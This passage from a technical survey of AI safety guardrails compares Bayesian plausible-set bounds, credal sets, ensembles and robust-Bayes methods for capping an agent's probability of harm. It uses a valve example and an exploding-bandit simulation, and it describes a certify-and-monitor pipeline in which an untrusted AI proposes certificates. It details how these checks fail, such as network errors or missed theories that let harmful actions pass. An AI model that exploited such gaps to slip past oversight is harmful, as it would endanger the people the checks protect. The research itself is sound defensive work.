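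For long lists of theories, a low temperature also makes it easier for the sampler to get stuck on one good theory and miss a better one elsewhere. To reduce this risk, developers can lower the temperature gradually, which Bengio and colleagues note is a decades-old technique in optimisation. At any temperature, sampling can prove only that the worst case is at least as bad as the theory it has found, so the bound may be too low if the sampler misses a more dangerous theory.

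### One wrong weight

At δ = 0.05, the plausible set for the valve had a cutoff of α = 0.016. Suppose the network reports the weight of the stuck-gauge theory as 0.01 instead of 0.02 and gives the remaining 0.01 to the theory that the gauge works.

| | Exact posterior | Network's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the stuck-gauge theory | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Is it in the plausible set? | Yes | No |
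| Bound from the plausible set | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Posterior predictive | 0.0169 | 0.0109 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the guardrail now allows an action that it should have rejected. Any underestimate of more than 20 per cent would have the same effect, because it would take the weight below 0.016. The posterior predictive is more stable and falls by about a third.

Training does little to correct this mistake. The loss for the stuck-gauge theory is (ln 0.5)², or 0.48, but the network draws that theory only once in 100 times, so the mistake adds about 0.005 to the average loss. Developers could train the network on dangerous theories more often, if they know which theories are dangerous.

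Lowering the cutoff to allow for errors helps only if the developers know how large the errors can be. A cutoff of 0.008 keeps the theory in the set if the network underestimates its weight by a factor of 2, but with a factor of 3 the estimate is 0.0067 and the theory drops out again. Overestimating a theory's weight is less dangerous because it usually keeps an unnecessary theory in the set and loosens the bound.

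### Credal neural networks and ensembles

Developers can also get a credal set directly from neural networks. The usual way is to train an ensemble of several networks for the same task and build the set from their different predictions. A credal ensemble keeps either the convex hull of the predictions or an interval for each outcome, from the lowest prediction to the highest, whereas an ordinary ensemble averages them.

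Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured the computing time of five methods, each using five networks to classify small images. Each method took about two seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor to produce predictions for the test images.

| Method | Training (seconds) | Computing the set's uncertainty (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
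| Ordinary ensemble, intervals | 6,260 | 124 |
| Ordinary ensemble, convex hull | 6,260 | 308 |
| Networks trained for different degrees of change in the data | 6,568 | 116 |
| Networks that stop training at different levels of fit | 6,680 | 133 |
| Networks that output a lower and an upper probability | 6,760 | 165 |

The last column gives the time taken to find the highest and lowest entropy in each set. A guardrail doesn't need this calculation, because the upper probability of harm over the hull is the highest of the five predictions. For a guardrail, training takes the most time, at about 1,250 seconds per network. At that rate, an ensemble of 20 would take about seven hours. Training 20 copies is manageable for a small image classifier but hardly feasible for a frontier language model.

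Researchers usually judge these methods by how well their uncertainty estimates distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, Wang and colleagues' method with 20 networks scored 92.5, against 90.6 for an ordinary ensemble. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks with lower and upper outputs had smaller calibration errors than ordinary ensembles. Neither result shows that the upper probability is at least as high as the true probability.

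Some credal ensembles discard outliers, which suits average performance better than a harm bound, because a discarded network might be the only one that predicts harm. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps 12 of 20 networks in some of its experiments to balance the size of the set against its coverage. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses 10 networks and keeps them all, because earlier work found this best for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

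*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) computes an interval for each outcome's probability from one trained model. The method adds a constant to the model's score for an outcome, which raises or lowers that outcome's probability on all inputs, until the probability the model gives the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. The probabilities reached on the way form the interval. The method needs no retraining, so it works with large pretrained models. It detected unfamiliar images slightly less well than ensembles of, for example, 10 networks.

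The interval can still be too low when the model underestimates the probability of harm. The earlier action causes harm in 1.39 per cent of all cases but in 40 per cent of cases from a rare context. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 cases gives harm a probability of 1.39 per cent in every context. With the fraction set at 0.05, the upper end of the interval is only about 1.7 per cent, even in the rare context, because the same constant is added in every context.

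### Which bounds can a checker confirm?

If a credal world model is explicit, a small program can check a bound that an untrusted AI has found. For a rectangular model, the AI supplies a certificate that assigns a number to each state, and the checker confirms it by solving one linear programme per state. The bound is valid but can be loose, as it was for the diverter. For a tree-shaped credal network, assuming epistemic irrelevance also gives a valid but possibly loose bound in polynomial time, even where the exact bound under strong independence is NP-hard to compute.

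A neural posterior allows only part of such a check. The weights of the theories a search has found add up to a lower limit on Z, the total weight of all theories. Suppose the search finds only the theory that the gauge works. Using its weight alone as Z gives the stuck-gauge theory a ratio of posterior to prior of 0.067 instead of 0.06. Underestimating Z can only raise these ratios, so the set of theories whose ratio is at least δ can only grow, and it keeps its guarantee of containing the true theory. The checker still cannot confirm that no undiscovered theory in the set predicts more harm without a proof covering every theory, which is as hard to obtain as a credal upper probability.

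An ensemble's credal set is no easier to check. A program can confirm that the highest of five predictions is 0.05, but that doesn't show the true probability is 0.05 or less. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) uses linear programming to test whether a known distribution lies inside the convex hull of the predictions. This test requires the true distribution. Researchers approximate it for some datasets by having many people label each example, but no such labels exist for a proposed action in a chemical plant.

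A bound can be checked when its model, credal or Bayesian, has been written down. If the model lists 1,000 theories whose predictions are easy to compute, a checker needs no neural network to recompute every posterior weight and find the highest harm probability in the plausible set.

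## Simulations of guardrails and measured tightness

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 in a simulated game called the exploding bandit. They used a list of 1,024 theories, which is short enough for a computer to calculate every posterior weight exactly.

### The exploding bandit

In each episode, an agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its feature list and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones have a 1. Every reward includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The program draws the features and the hidden list at random at the start of each episode. A theory is one possible hidden list, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, each with a prior weight of 1/1,024.

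Harm occurs if a reward exceeds a threshold E, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. Bengio and colleagues set E to the expected mean reward of the best arm, about 4.1. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, and it is 2.7 times as likely to choose one arm as another whose expected reward is 2 lower. This preference makes explosions more likely, much as pursuing profit can conflict with safety.

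The rules of the game determine how dangerous each kind of arm is.

| Mean reward of the arm | Share of arms | Probability of explosion per step | Average total reward from using only this arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.0009 | 25 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.017 | 41 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.13 | 22 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.45 | 9 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.81 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 2% | 0.97 or more | About 6 to 10 |

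Arms with a mean reward of 2 earn the most over an episode, because arms with higher mean rewards usually explode early. Reward and safety therefore conflict less than they appear to in a single step.

### Deaths and rewards under four guardrails

Each guardrail rejects an arm if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. If it rejects all ten arms, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and recorded the average reward and how often the agent died in an explosion.

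| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all theories | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, generally less reward than with the truth |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Highest harm probability in a large plausible set | Few deaths and little reward, even at larger C |
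| Proposition 4.5, middling α | The same, with a smaller set | Similar to the posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | The same, with very few theories | Frequent deaths and, up to a point, more reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | Harm probability under the theory with the largest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a small α |

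Even the guardrail that uses the true harm probability allows many explosions at C = 0.1, because the threshold applies to one step at a time. If every step carried a harm probability of 0.1, the agent would die in 93 per cent of episodes. In this game, C = 0.1 allows arms with a mean reward of up to 2, and pulling such an arm for 25 steps causes an explosion 35 per cent of the time. Keeping the risk below 10 per cent over the whole episode would require a threshold of about 0.004 per step.

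The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case over the average. At intermediate values of α the two did about equally well, and small values were safer only because the guardrail rejected almost everything.

### Why a small α stops the game

The source of this overcaution is visible at the first step. Before any data, all theories have equal weight, so the nth-ranked theory has 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. The plausible set therefore starts with about 1/α theories, or all 1,024 if 1/α is larger. By Proposition 4.5, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α.

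| α | Theories in the first plausible set | Guaranteed probability that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | None |
| 0.01 | 100 | None |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.0005 | 1,024 | 49% |
| 0.0001 | 1,024 | 90% |

A guardrail with any guarantee must therefore begin with every theory in its set. Under the worst theory for an arm, all its features give rewards. An arm with three features then has a mean reward of 3 and a harm probability of 0.13, so a threshold of 0.10 rules it out. Only arms with at most two features pass. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 allows the same arms at this point, because with equal weights it also selects the most dangerous theory.

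| Guardrail at C = 0.10 | Arms it allows at the first step | Share of arms | Episodes that get past the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | Mean reward of at most 2 | 53% | 97% |
| Posterior predictive | At most 4 features | 38% | 99% |
| Worst case over all theories | At most 2 features | 5% | 43% |

In 57 per cent of episodes, the guardrail that takes the worst case over all theories ends the game before the agent has gained any reward or learned anything. It can become less strict only as the agent learns from the few arms it allows. If the agent finds that both features of an allowed arm add no reward, the guardrail will also allow an arm with those two features and two others, because its worst-case mean reward is 2. But learning this can take most of an episode. When the mean rewards under the truth and a rival theory differ by 1, each step shifts the log-odds by only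 0.5 on average, so with α = 0.0001 it takes about 18 steps to exclude the rival.

These figures also show that comparing guardrails at the same threshold is misleading. At the first step, the posterior predictive at C = 0.01 allows the same arms as the worst case at C = 0.10, namely those with at most two features. A fairer comparison would adjust each guardrail's threshold until the death rates matched, then compare the rewards.

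Ending the episode when every arm fails the check is harsh. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) instead treats abstention as an ordinary action. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy whose losses may be irreparable. It has no mentor to ask for help. Adding the option to abstain to the bandit would let the agent wait, but it would learn nothing while waiting.

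### How tight the bound was

To measure tightness, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose arms uniformly at random for another 10,000 episodes, with the guardrail and the explosions switched off. They recorded how often the bound from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true harm probability. At larger values of α, the bound held far more often than guaranteed. One reason is that the guarantee counts only cases in which the true theory stays in the set. When the true theory drops out, another theory in the set may still give a high enough harm probability.

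The overall frequency hides failures on dangerous actions, where they matter most. Bengio and colleagues looked separately at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, and at large α the bound was usually below 0.5. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions. This can easily happen because only about 22 per cent of arms have a mean reward of 4 or more. If the bound were too low for 70 per cent of these and high enough for all the others, it would still hold for 84 per cent of arms.

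Dangerous arms are probably harder to estimate because they are unusual. The average arm has a mean reward of 2.5, and until there is contrary data, the posterior gives most weight to theories in which an arm's mean reward is close to what its features predict. With α near 1, the plausible set contains little more than the most probable theory, so the bound has almost no margin for an arm whose mean reward is much higher than expected.

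The test also gave the guardrail better data than it would have in use, because an agent that chooses uniformly tries every arm, including the dangerous ones that a working guardrail would reject.

### What an exact posterior leaves untested

Bengio describes these simulations as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. The true theory is always among the candidates, and the program draws it from the same uniform distribution that the guardrail uses as its prior, which is a stronger condition than realizability. The posterior predictive therefore accurately gives the long-run rate of harm. The main argument for taking the worst case, that the weights on the theories may be wrong, doesn't apply in these simulations.

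The bound can be far too low when none of the theories is true. If the standard deviation of the noise is really 2 but all 1,024 theories assume 1, an arm with two features that both raise the reward explodes with probability 0.145 per step. No theory gives this arm a harm probability above 0.017, so the bound is more than eight times too low even if the plausible set includes every theory. An agent that pulled this arm at every step would cause an explosion in 98 per cent of episodes.

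A credal set that allowed any standard deviation from 1 to 2 would give this arm an upper harm probability of 0.145, so a guardrail with C = 0.10 would reject it. If the standard deviation is in fact 1 and the mean rewards are known, the best arm that the credal guardrail allows has a mean reward of 1 and earns about 25 per episode, compared with 41 for the rejected arm. If the standard deviation were 3, the credal bound would also be too low.

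The bandit gives the agent unusually good information about danger, because the probability of an explosion depends only on an arm's mean reward, which the agent can estimate from harmless steps. In the chemical plant, by contrast, a hundred normal pressure readings may reveal little about what happens when a gauge is stuck.

The agent is also a weak test of the guardrail. It chooses arms using the same posterior as the guardrail, so it has no extra information about which arms are more dangerous than the guardrail estimates, and it doesn't search for them. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of neural network errors, because the posterior is exact.

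### Sets from a posterior and sets from concentration inequalities

Older work on robust Markov decision processes makes a comparison similar to one missing from the bandit experiment, between a plausible set and a credal set built without a prior. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) start from a fixed log of state transitions, build a set of distributions for each state and action, and compute a lower bound on a policy's total reward. If the only reward is a penalty for harm, this is equivalent to an upper bound on expected harm.

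The standard set uses a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far observed frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities. With n observations of one action in one state, S states, A actions and an allowed error rate δ, this Hoeffding set contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

√((2/n) × ln(S × A × 2^S ÷ δ)).

The guarantee needs no prior, but the 2^S term means it requires many observations. With one action and δ = 0.05, reducing the allowed difference to 0.2 takes about 400 observations per state for a model with 5 states and about 3,800 for one with 100 states. If the value of the states is known to rise or fall in a fixed order, a smaller set is enough, and the 100-state model needs only about 610 observations per state.

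Petrik and Russell's first alternative is a Bayesian credible region, the smallest set of the same shape, centred on the posterior mean, that contains the true distribution with the required posterior probability. Their second alternative, RSVF, alternates between finding the best policy and enlarging the set just enough to give a safe bound for that policy. The resulting set is not designed to contain the true distribution.

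In one of their examples, a system has moved from a state with one action three times to state 1, twice to state 2 and five times to state 3. The true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the prior is uniform. If state 2 represents harm, the formulas give roughly the following bounds at 90 per cent confidence.

| Method | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0.72 |
| Bayesian credible region | 0.54 |
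| RSVF, for this one harm | 0.47 |
| Posterior predictive, no safety guarantee | 0.23 |
| True probability | 0.20 |

For a single kind of harm, RSVF's bound is a high quantile of the posterior for the harm probability. The credible region gives a looser bound because it also protects against errors in the probabilities of the other two states.

Petrik and Russell tested the methods on four simulated problems. A violation means that the lower bound on reward was above the true value.

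| Problem | Prior | Tightness of the bounds | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision with five outcomes, 95% confidence | Uniform | RSVF tightest, then credible region, then Hoeffding | 0% for Hoeffding and credible region, about 5% for RSVF |
| One stock-keeping decision, 95% confidence | Informative, on average demand | The same order, with a larger gain for the credible region | Almost the same |
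| RiverSwim, a standard test problem, 95% confidence | Uniform | Credible region slightly tighter than Hoeffding, RSVF much tighter | 0% for all three |
| Control of a growing population, 90% confidence | Informative, from a growth model | RSVF tightest, then credible region | 0% for all three |

In the first problem, RSVF's error rate of 5 per cent was exactly what the designers had allowed, so the other two methods were looser than necessary. Each of these rates comes from 200 simulated datasets, which is enough to distinguish 0 from 5 per cent but not to measure either precisely. The estimate that used only the average transition probabilities was even tighter than RSVF, but gave no meaningful safety guarantee.

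Even RSVF never failed in the last two problems, which involve sequences of decisions, so its bounds were still looser than the confidence level required. Petrik and Russell expect sets of other shapes and a weaker form of rectangularity to help. Part of the looseness also comes from dividing δ among all the states and actions to allow for an error in any of them.

These results favour the Bayesian sets partly because the program draws the true probabilities from the prior, in the single-decision problems as in the bandit. The Hoeffding set's coverage guarantee holds for any true distribution, while the Bayesian sets' guarantee depends on the prior. Petrik and Russell do not compare the Bayesian sets with the Hoeffding set when the prior is wrong, a case in which the Hoeffding set should have the advantage.

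RSVF's tightness could also be a weakness in a guardrail, because its guarantee covers only the policy it computes, whereas a confidence region covers all policies at once. If a guardrail calculated a separate 95 per cent bound for each of 10,000 possible actions, about 500 of the bounds would be too low on average. This may be acceptable if the agent knows no more than the guardrail, because the agent cannot tell which bounds those are. An agent with better information could choose an action whose bound is too low, so the looser bound from a region that covers every action at once is safer against it.

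Neither experiment compares a guardrail that uses a credal world model with one that uses a Bayesian posterior on the same task. The four guardrails in the bandit all use a posterior or the truth, and Petrik and Russell compare sets for planning, without an agent whose proposals need checking. The bandit could test this if the program drew the hidden list or the noise from a distribution that doesn't match the prior and compared rewards at equal death rates.

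## Ways to combine a posterior with a credal set

The plausible set that Bengio and colleagues use already combines a posterior with a credal set. The posterior selects the theories in the set, and their convex hull is a credal set that gives the same harm bound as the plausible set for a single action. The two bounds can differ once new data arrive or a plan has several steps.

### The hull over time

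At δ = 0.05, the plausible set for the valve contains theories A (the gauge works), B (it reads low) and C (it is stuck), and the bound is 0.60. If one more reading arrives that is half as probable under C as under A or B, the weight of C falls from 0.02 to about 0.010, below the cutoff of 0.016, and the bound drops to 0.05. If the convex hull of the original set were stored and updated by the generalised Bayes rule instead, it would still contain C and the bound would stay at 0.60.

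A combined system therefore has to store the posterior and rebuild the hull after every observation. Rebuilding also lets an excluded theory return if later readings favour it. If C returns halfway through a plan, the guardrail will reject steps it approved at the start, so the plan needs a safe stopping point at each step.

Plans with several steps raise another problem. Suppose the plausible set contains only A and B, and the agent wants to open the valve and then pump out the tank. Pumping can buckle the tank if the pressure is as low as the gauge shows, so it is riskier under A.

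| | Opening the valve | Pumping out | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| Theory B | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Worst case chosen afresh at each step | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.107 |

As with the diverter, rectangularity loosens the bound, enough that a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would reject the plan. Each theory in a plausible set describes a whole history, so the correct bound is the smaller figure, 0.061. A verifier can compute it by analysing each theory separately and taking the maximum, which is practical when the set is small.

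### A class of priors in place of one

Statisticians have long combined Bayesian updating with sets of distributions. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. A standard method replaces the prior π₀ with a class of priors, which Sivaganesan and Berger write as

(1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where q can be any distribution in a chosen collection. The prior keeps a share 1 − ε of its weight, and the rest is free to move. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the range of posterior probabilities that such a class produces.

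With ε = 0.05, the result for the valve depends heavily on where the free weight may go and whether it is assigned before or after updating on the readings.

| What the free 5 per cent can do | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Move among A, B and C in the prior | 0.019 |
| Move among A, B and C in the posterior | 0.046 |
| Go anywhere in the posterior, including to certain harm | 0.066 |
| Go in the prior to an unlisted theory that predicts certain harm and fits the readings as well as A | 0.14 |

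The third figure, 0.95 × 0.0169 + 0.05 × 1, can be read as a long-run rate. If the posterior weights are right except for 5 per cent of the total, at most about 660 of 10,000 such actions will cause harm, even if all the misplaced weight belongs to worlds that nobody listed. It does not bound the risk of a particular opening, which is still 0.60 if the gauge is stuck. It also can't fall below 0.05 however much data arrive, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would never allow any action.

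If the free weight varies in the prior, later data can reduce or increase its influence. Suppose the log holds 20 readings that each had a probability of 1/2 under A. An unlisted theory made to predict exactly those readings gives them about a million times the probability that A does. If it also predicts harm with certainty, a prior weight of one in a million raises the probability of harm to about 0.74.

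Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, call learning and robustness "to some degree, antagonistic". Limiting how well any theory may fit the data removes the problem above. But if no theory can fit more than twice as well as another, the data can never change the odds between two theories by more than a factor of two. Sivaganesan and Berger instead restrict q, for example to distributions with a single peak, and this can only narrow the range.

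Berger and Berliner also discuss selecting the prior in the class that makes the data most probable. For the valve, this would move the free 5 per cent to A and lower the estimate from 0.0169 to 0.0149, which is the wrong direction for a harm bound.

### Weights on sets of theories

A posterior can also assign weights to credal sets rather than single theories. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm within each set and averages these values using the weights. This gives the ordinary Bayesian average if every set contains one theory, and the worst case over all theories if a single set contains them all. The prior over laws in infra-Bayesianism has the same structure, but it averages regret instead of the probability of harm.

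For the valve, suppose engineers trust the weight of 0.90 on A but not the division of the other 0.10 between B and C. The estimate becomes

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.061.

Grouping A with C instead gives 0.92 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.556, because C's harm probability now applies to nearly all the weight. The estimate is a valid long-run rate if each group's total weight is right, no matter how that weight is divided within the group.

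Updating these weights is harder than updating weights on single theories, because a set of theories does not give the data a single probability. Suppose the engineers start with a prior weight of 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B and C together. After the readings, the weight of the pair lies between 0.04 and 0.15, depending on how the 2/3 was divided. The upper probability of harm is then 0.026, less than half of the 0.061 obtained by trusting the posterior total. The 0.026 bound is tighter because the readings are evidence against C, but it is reliable only if the prior total is.

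*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) builds a credal set around each theory in a parametric family and averages the worst cases over the posterior. If the sets are small and defined by relative entropy, the result is approximately the posterior mean of the loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This method allows for each theory being slightly wrong, but a theory with little posterior weight still contributes little.

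### One parameter from the average to the worst case

In the smooth ambiguity model, a single parameter moves the estimate from the posterior average to the worst case. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (2002 working paper, published 2005), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji compute an action's expected payoff under each theory, apply a function φ to each payoff, and average the results over the theories. This gives the ordinary Bayesian average if φ is a straight line, while a concave φ, which bends downwards, gives low payoffs extra influence.

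Klibanoff and colleagues show that if adding the same amount to every expected payoff never changes the person's preferences, φ is either a straight line or an exponential. With a cautious exponential, let harm have a payoff of −1 and no harm a payoff of 0. If theory i has weight wᵢ and harm probability hᵢ, the action is as bad as one with a known harm probability of

H = (1/κ) × ln(Σ wᵢ e^(κhᵢ)),

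where κ measures the aversion to ambiguity.

| κ | H for the valve |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.0169 |
| 1 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.56 |
| Without limit | 0.60 |

The guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 starts to reject the valve at a κ of about 6.3. In maximin, a larger credal set can mean either less information or more caution. Klibanoff and colleagues separate the two by using the weights to represent what the person knows and φ to represent their attitude to it.

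A worst-case problem gives the same numbers. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) rewrites the smooth model as a minimisation over alternative priors. For the exponential φ, an adversary chooses new posterior weights to maximise the average harm minus a penalty, which is 1/κ times the relative entropy between the new weights and the old. At κ = 5, the adversary raises the weight of C from 0.02 to 0.29. The average harm becomes 0.175, and subtracting the penalty of 0.107 leaves about 0.069. According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), economists call the wider family of penalised worst cases variational preferences.

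H can be lower than the true probability of harm. If the truth has weight w, its harm probability is at most H + ln(1/w)/κ. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit which implies that, with probability at least 0.90, w never falls below 1/30 here. The lowest corrected bound that any κ gives for the valve is then about 0.56, while the plausible set gave 0.05 at the same confidence.

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) turns the posterior into an actual credal set, also with one parameter. In its main example, the set contains the average prediction of every reweighted posterior in which no group of theories has more than 1/(1 − β) times its original weight. The upper probability of harm is the average harm probability over the most dangerous 1 − β of the posterior weight. At β = 0.95, the weight of C can rise twentyfold, to 0.40,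 and the remaining 0.60 goes to B, so the bound is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.27.

Such a set contains the true theory itself whenever that theory's posterior weight is at least 1 − β. If 1 − β is set to δ times the true theory's prior weight, the resulting bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for the same reason that the plausible set's bound does.

| δ | Most dangerous share of the weight | Average over that share | Plausible set | Proposition 4.3 |
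|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

When C has dropped out of the plausible set, the average over the most dangerous share gives a looser bound than the set does, but the average changes gradually. At δ = 0.05, the network error that halved the weight of C opened the valve under the plausible set. The same error would lower the average only to 0.38, and the valve would stay shut. The average needs the same assumptions as the plausible set, including realizability.

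Van Oosten and Wang prove that, under a continuity condition, their credal set shrinks towards a single distribution as the posterior concentrates. They handle the possibility that every theory is wrong separately, by adding a margin based on relative entropy.

Their construction also corrects a problem that arises when harms vary in size. Banks measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose one theory predicts no loss, and another, equally probable, predicts a loss of 100 with probability 0.10. For the worst 5 per cent of cases, the expected shortfall is 0 under the first theory and 100 under the second, which average to 50. Under the averaged distribution, a loss of 100 has probability 0.05, so the expected shortfall is 100. Averaging the theories' separate risk figures therefore rewards a bank for being unsure which theory is right, and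 would do the same for an AI developer, whereas taking the worst case over the credal set does not.

### Sets fitted to data

Robust optimisation seeks decisions that do well under the worst distribution in a set, and researchers in the field build such sets from posteriors. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) describes two versions. The first contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the posterior predictive is at most a radius r. The second contains every distribution whose average relative entropy from the individual theories, weighted by the posterior, is at most r.

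For the valve's harm event with r = 0.05, these sets give upper probabilities of 0.071 and 0.018. The second is barely above the posterior predictive because averaging relative entropies centres the set near 0.0016, where A dominates. If r is below about 0.022, the second set is empty. In *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) report that their method gets better results on new data than an earlier Bayesian method in a stock-ordering problem. Making good stock decisions on average is a different goal from bounding the probability of a rare harm, and the second set shows how much these goals can differ.

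Unlike the hull of a plausible set, a ball around the posterior predictive can contain worlds outside the list of theories. The ball is valid without realizability if the truth lies within its radius r of the predictive, but the choice of r needs justification. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) warns that these sets inherit the posterior's sensitivity to wrong models. It proposes combining a more robust posterior with a different measure of distance.

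Conformal methods replace the assumption about r with calibration data. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) uses the conformal guarantee, which requires exchangeable data but works with any measure of error. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* distinguishes credal sets that are known to be valid, sets that are valid only part of the time, and sets of unknown validity. Sets of the third kind, including those from ordinary ensembles, have no guarantee until developers calibrate them.

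If the set has to contain the harm probability itself, each calibration case needs a known harm probability, not just an outcome. Estimating a probability of 0.05 to within a standard error of 0.01 takes about 475 trials, so 99 calibration cases would take about 47,000. That is feasible in a simulator or for minor faults, but not for explosions.

### A learned posterior proposes and a verifier certifies

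A learned posterior is good at finding theories that fit the data, and a formal verifier is good at proving what follows from the theories it is given, so the two programmes' tools can be used together.

1. A neural network that approximates the posterior draws theories, and a program recomputes each one's weight from its prior and its fit to the data.
2. The program keeps the theories above a cutoff. Engineers add hazards of their own that the data cannot remove.
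3. Engineers and AI systems translate each theory into a formal world model, and the hull of these models becomes the credal set.
4. An untrusted AI searches for a certificate that harm stays below the threshold under every model, and a small trusted program checks it.
5. During operation, a monitor compares observations with the models and switches to a backup controller if none of them fits.

The fourth and fifth steps match Ammann's current plans. She wants the infrastructure to store certificates with the world models they certify, retrieve counterexamples when a certificate fails, and use both in the next search. She also lists run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence. Certification closes one of the loopholes in a learned risk estimator that concern Bengio and colleagues, because the checker derives the harm probability from an explicit model rather than using the network's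 own estimate. However, the network still influences which theories the checker sees.

| Link | Assumption it needs | Example of failure for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing theories | The search finds every dangerous theory above the cutoff | The network never draws C |
| Cutting off the list | The truth is on the list, and its prior weight is high enough for the cutoff | The gauge is connected to the wrong tank |
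| Translating into formal models | The formal model gives at least the theory's harm probability | The model leaves out a pipe |
| Certifying | The checker is correct, and the model allows every change that can happen between steps | The gauge sticks halfway through the plan |
| Monitoring | A wrong model shows up in the observations before harm occurs | Two theories agree on every reading but disagree about harm |

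If the network misses C, the checker can correctly certify a bound of 0.05 while the true probability of harm is 0.60. The engineers' own list of hazards partly guards against this. If the list includes the stuck gauge, the bound stays at 0.60 whatever weight the network reports, and the valve stays shut until somebody inspects the gauge. But listed hazards keep their full effect on the bound even as evidence against them accumulates, so the engineers have to keep the list short or allow inspections to remove an item.

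### Can a bound be tight without realizability?

For an action that nobody has tried, no procedure can give a bound that is both useful and valid in every possible world. Suppose the action's true harm probability is 0.001, and consider a pessimistic world, like those of Cohen and Hutter, that matches the real one except that the action is certain to cause harm. The data collected so far have the same distribution in both worlds, so the procedure's bounds do too. If the bound is valid in the pessimistic world with probability at least 0.95, it must equal 1 there at least 95 per cent of the time. It must then equal 1 equally often in the real world, where it is 1,000 times too high.

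Every useful construction must therefore exclude the twin by assumption. The plausible set excludes the twin if the twin's prior weight is small enough. A contamination class limits the combined weight of all such twins to ε. Modellers can leave the twin out of a hand-built credal world model. A conformal method has no calibration cases for an untried action, and if it uses cases from other actions, it assumes that the new action resembles them.

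For actions that people have taken many times under stable conditions, exchangeability can replace realizability, and the bound can be tight. In the earlier example of an action with a rare context, about 9,900 of 10,000 recorded cases come from ordinary contexts, and about 99 of those involve harm. If conditions stay the same, a 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of harm in ordinary contexts is about 1.2 per cent, close to the true 1 per cent. For the rare context, the engineers can use the earlier credal hypothesis, which allows any probability of harm there. The guardrail then allows the action in 99 per cent of cases and leaves the rest to a person or a backup controller.

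This arrangement needs no complete theory of the plant, but it does need engineers who can recognise the rare context when it occurs.
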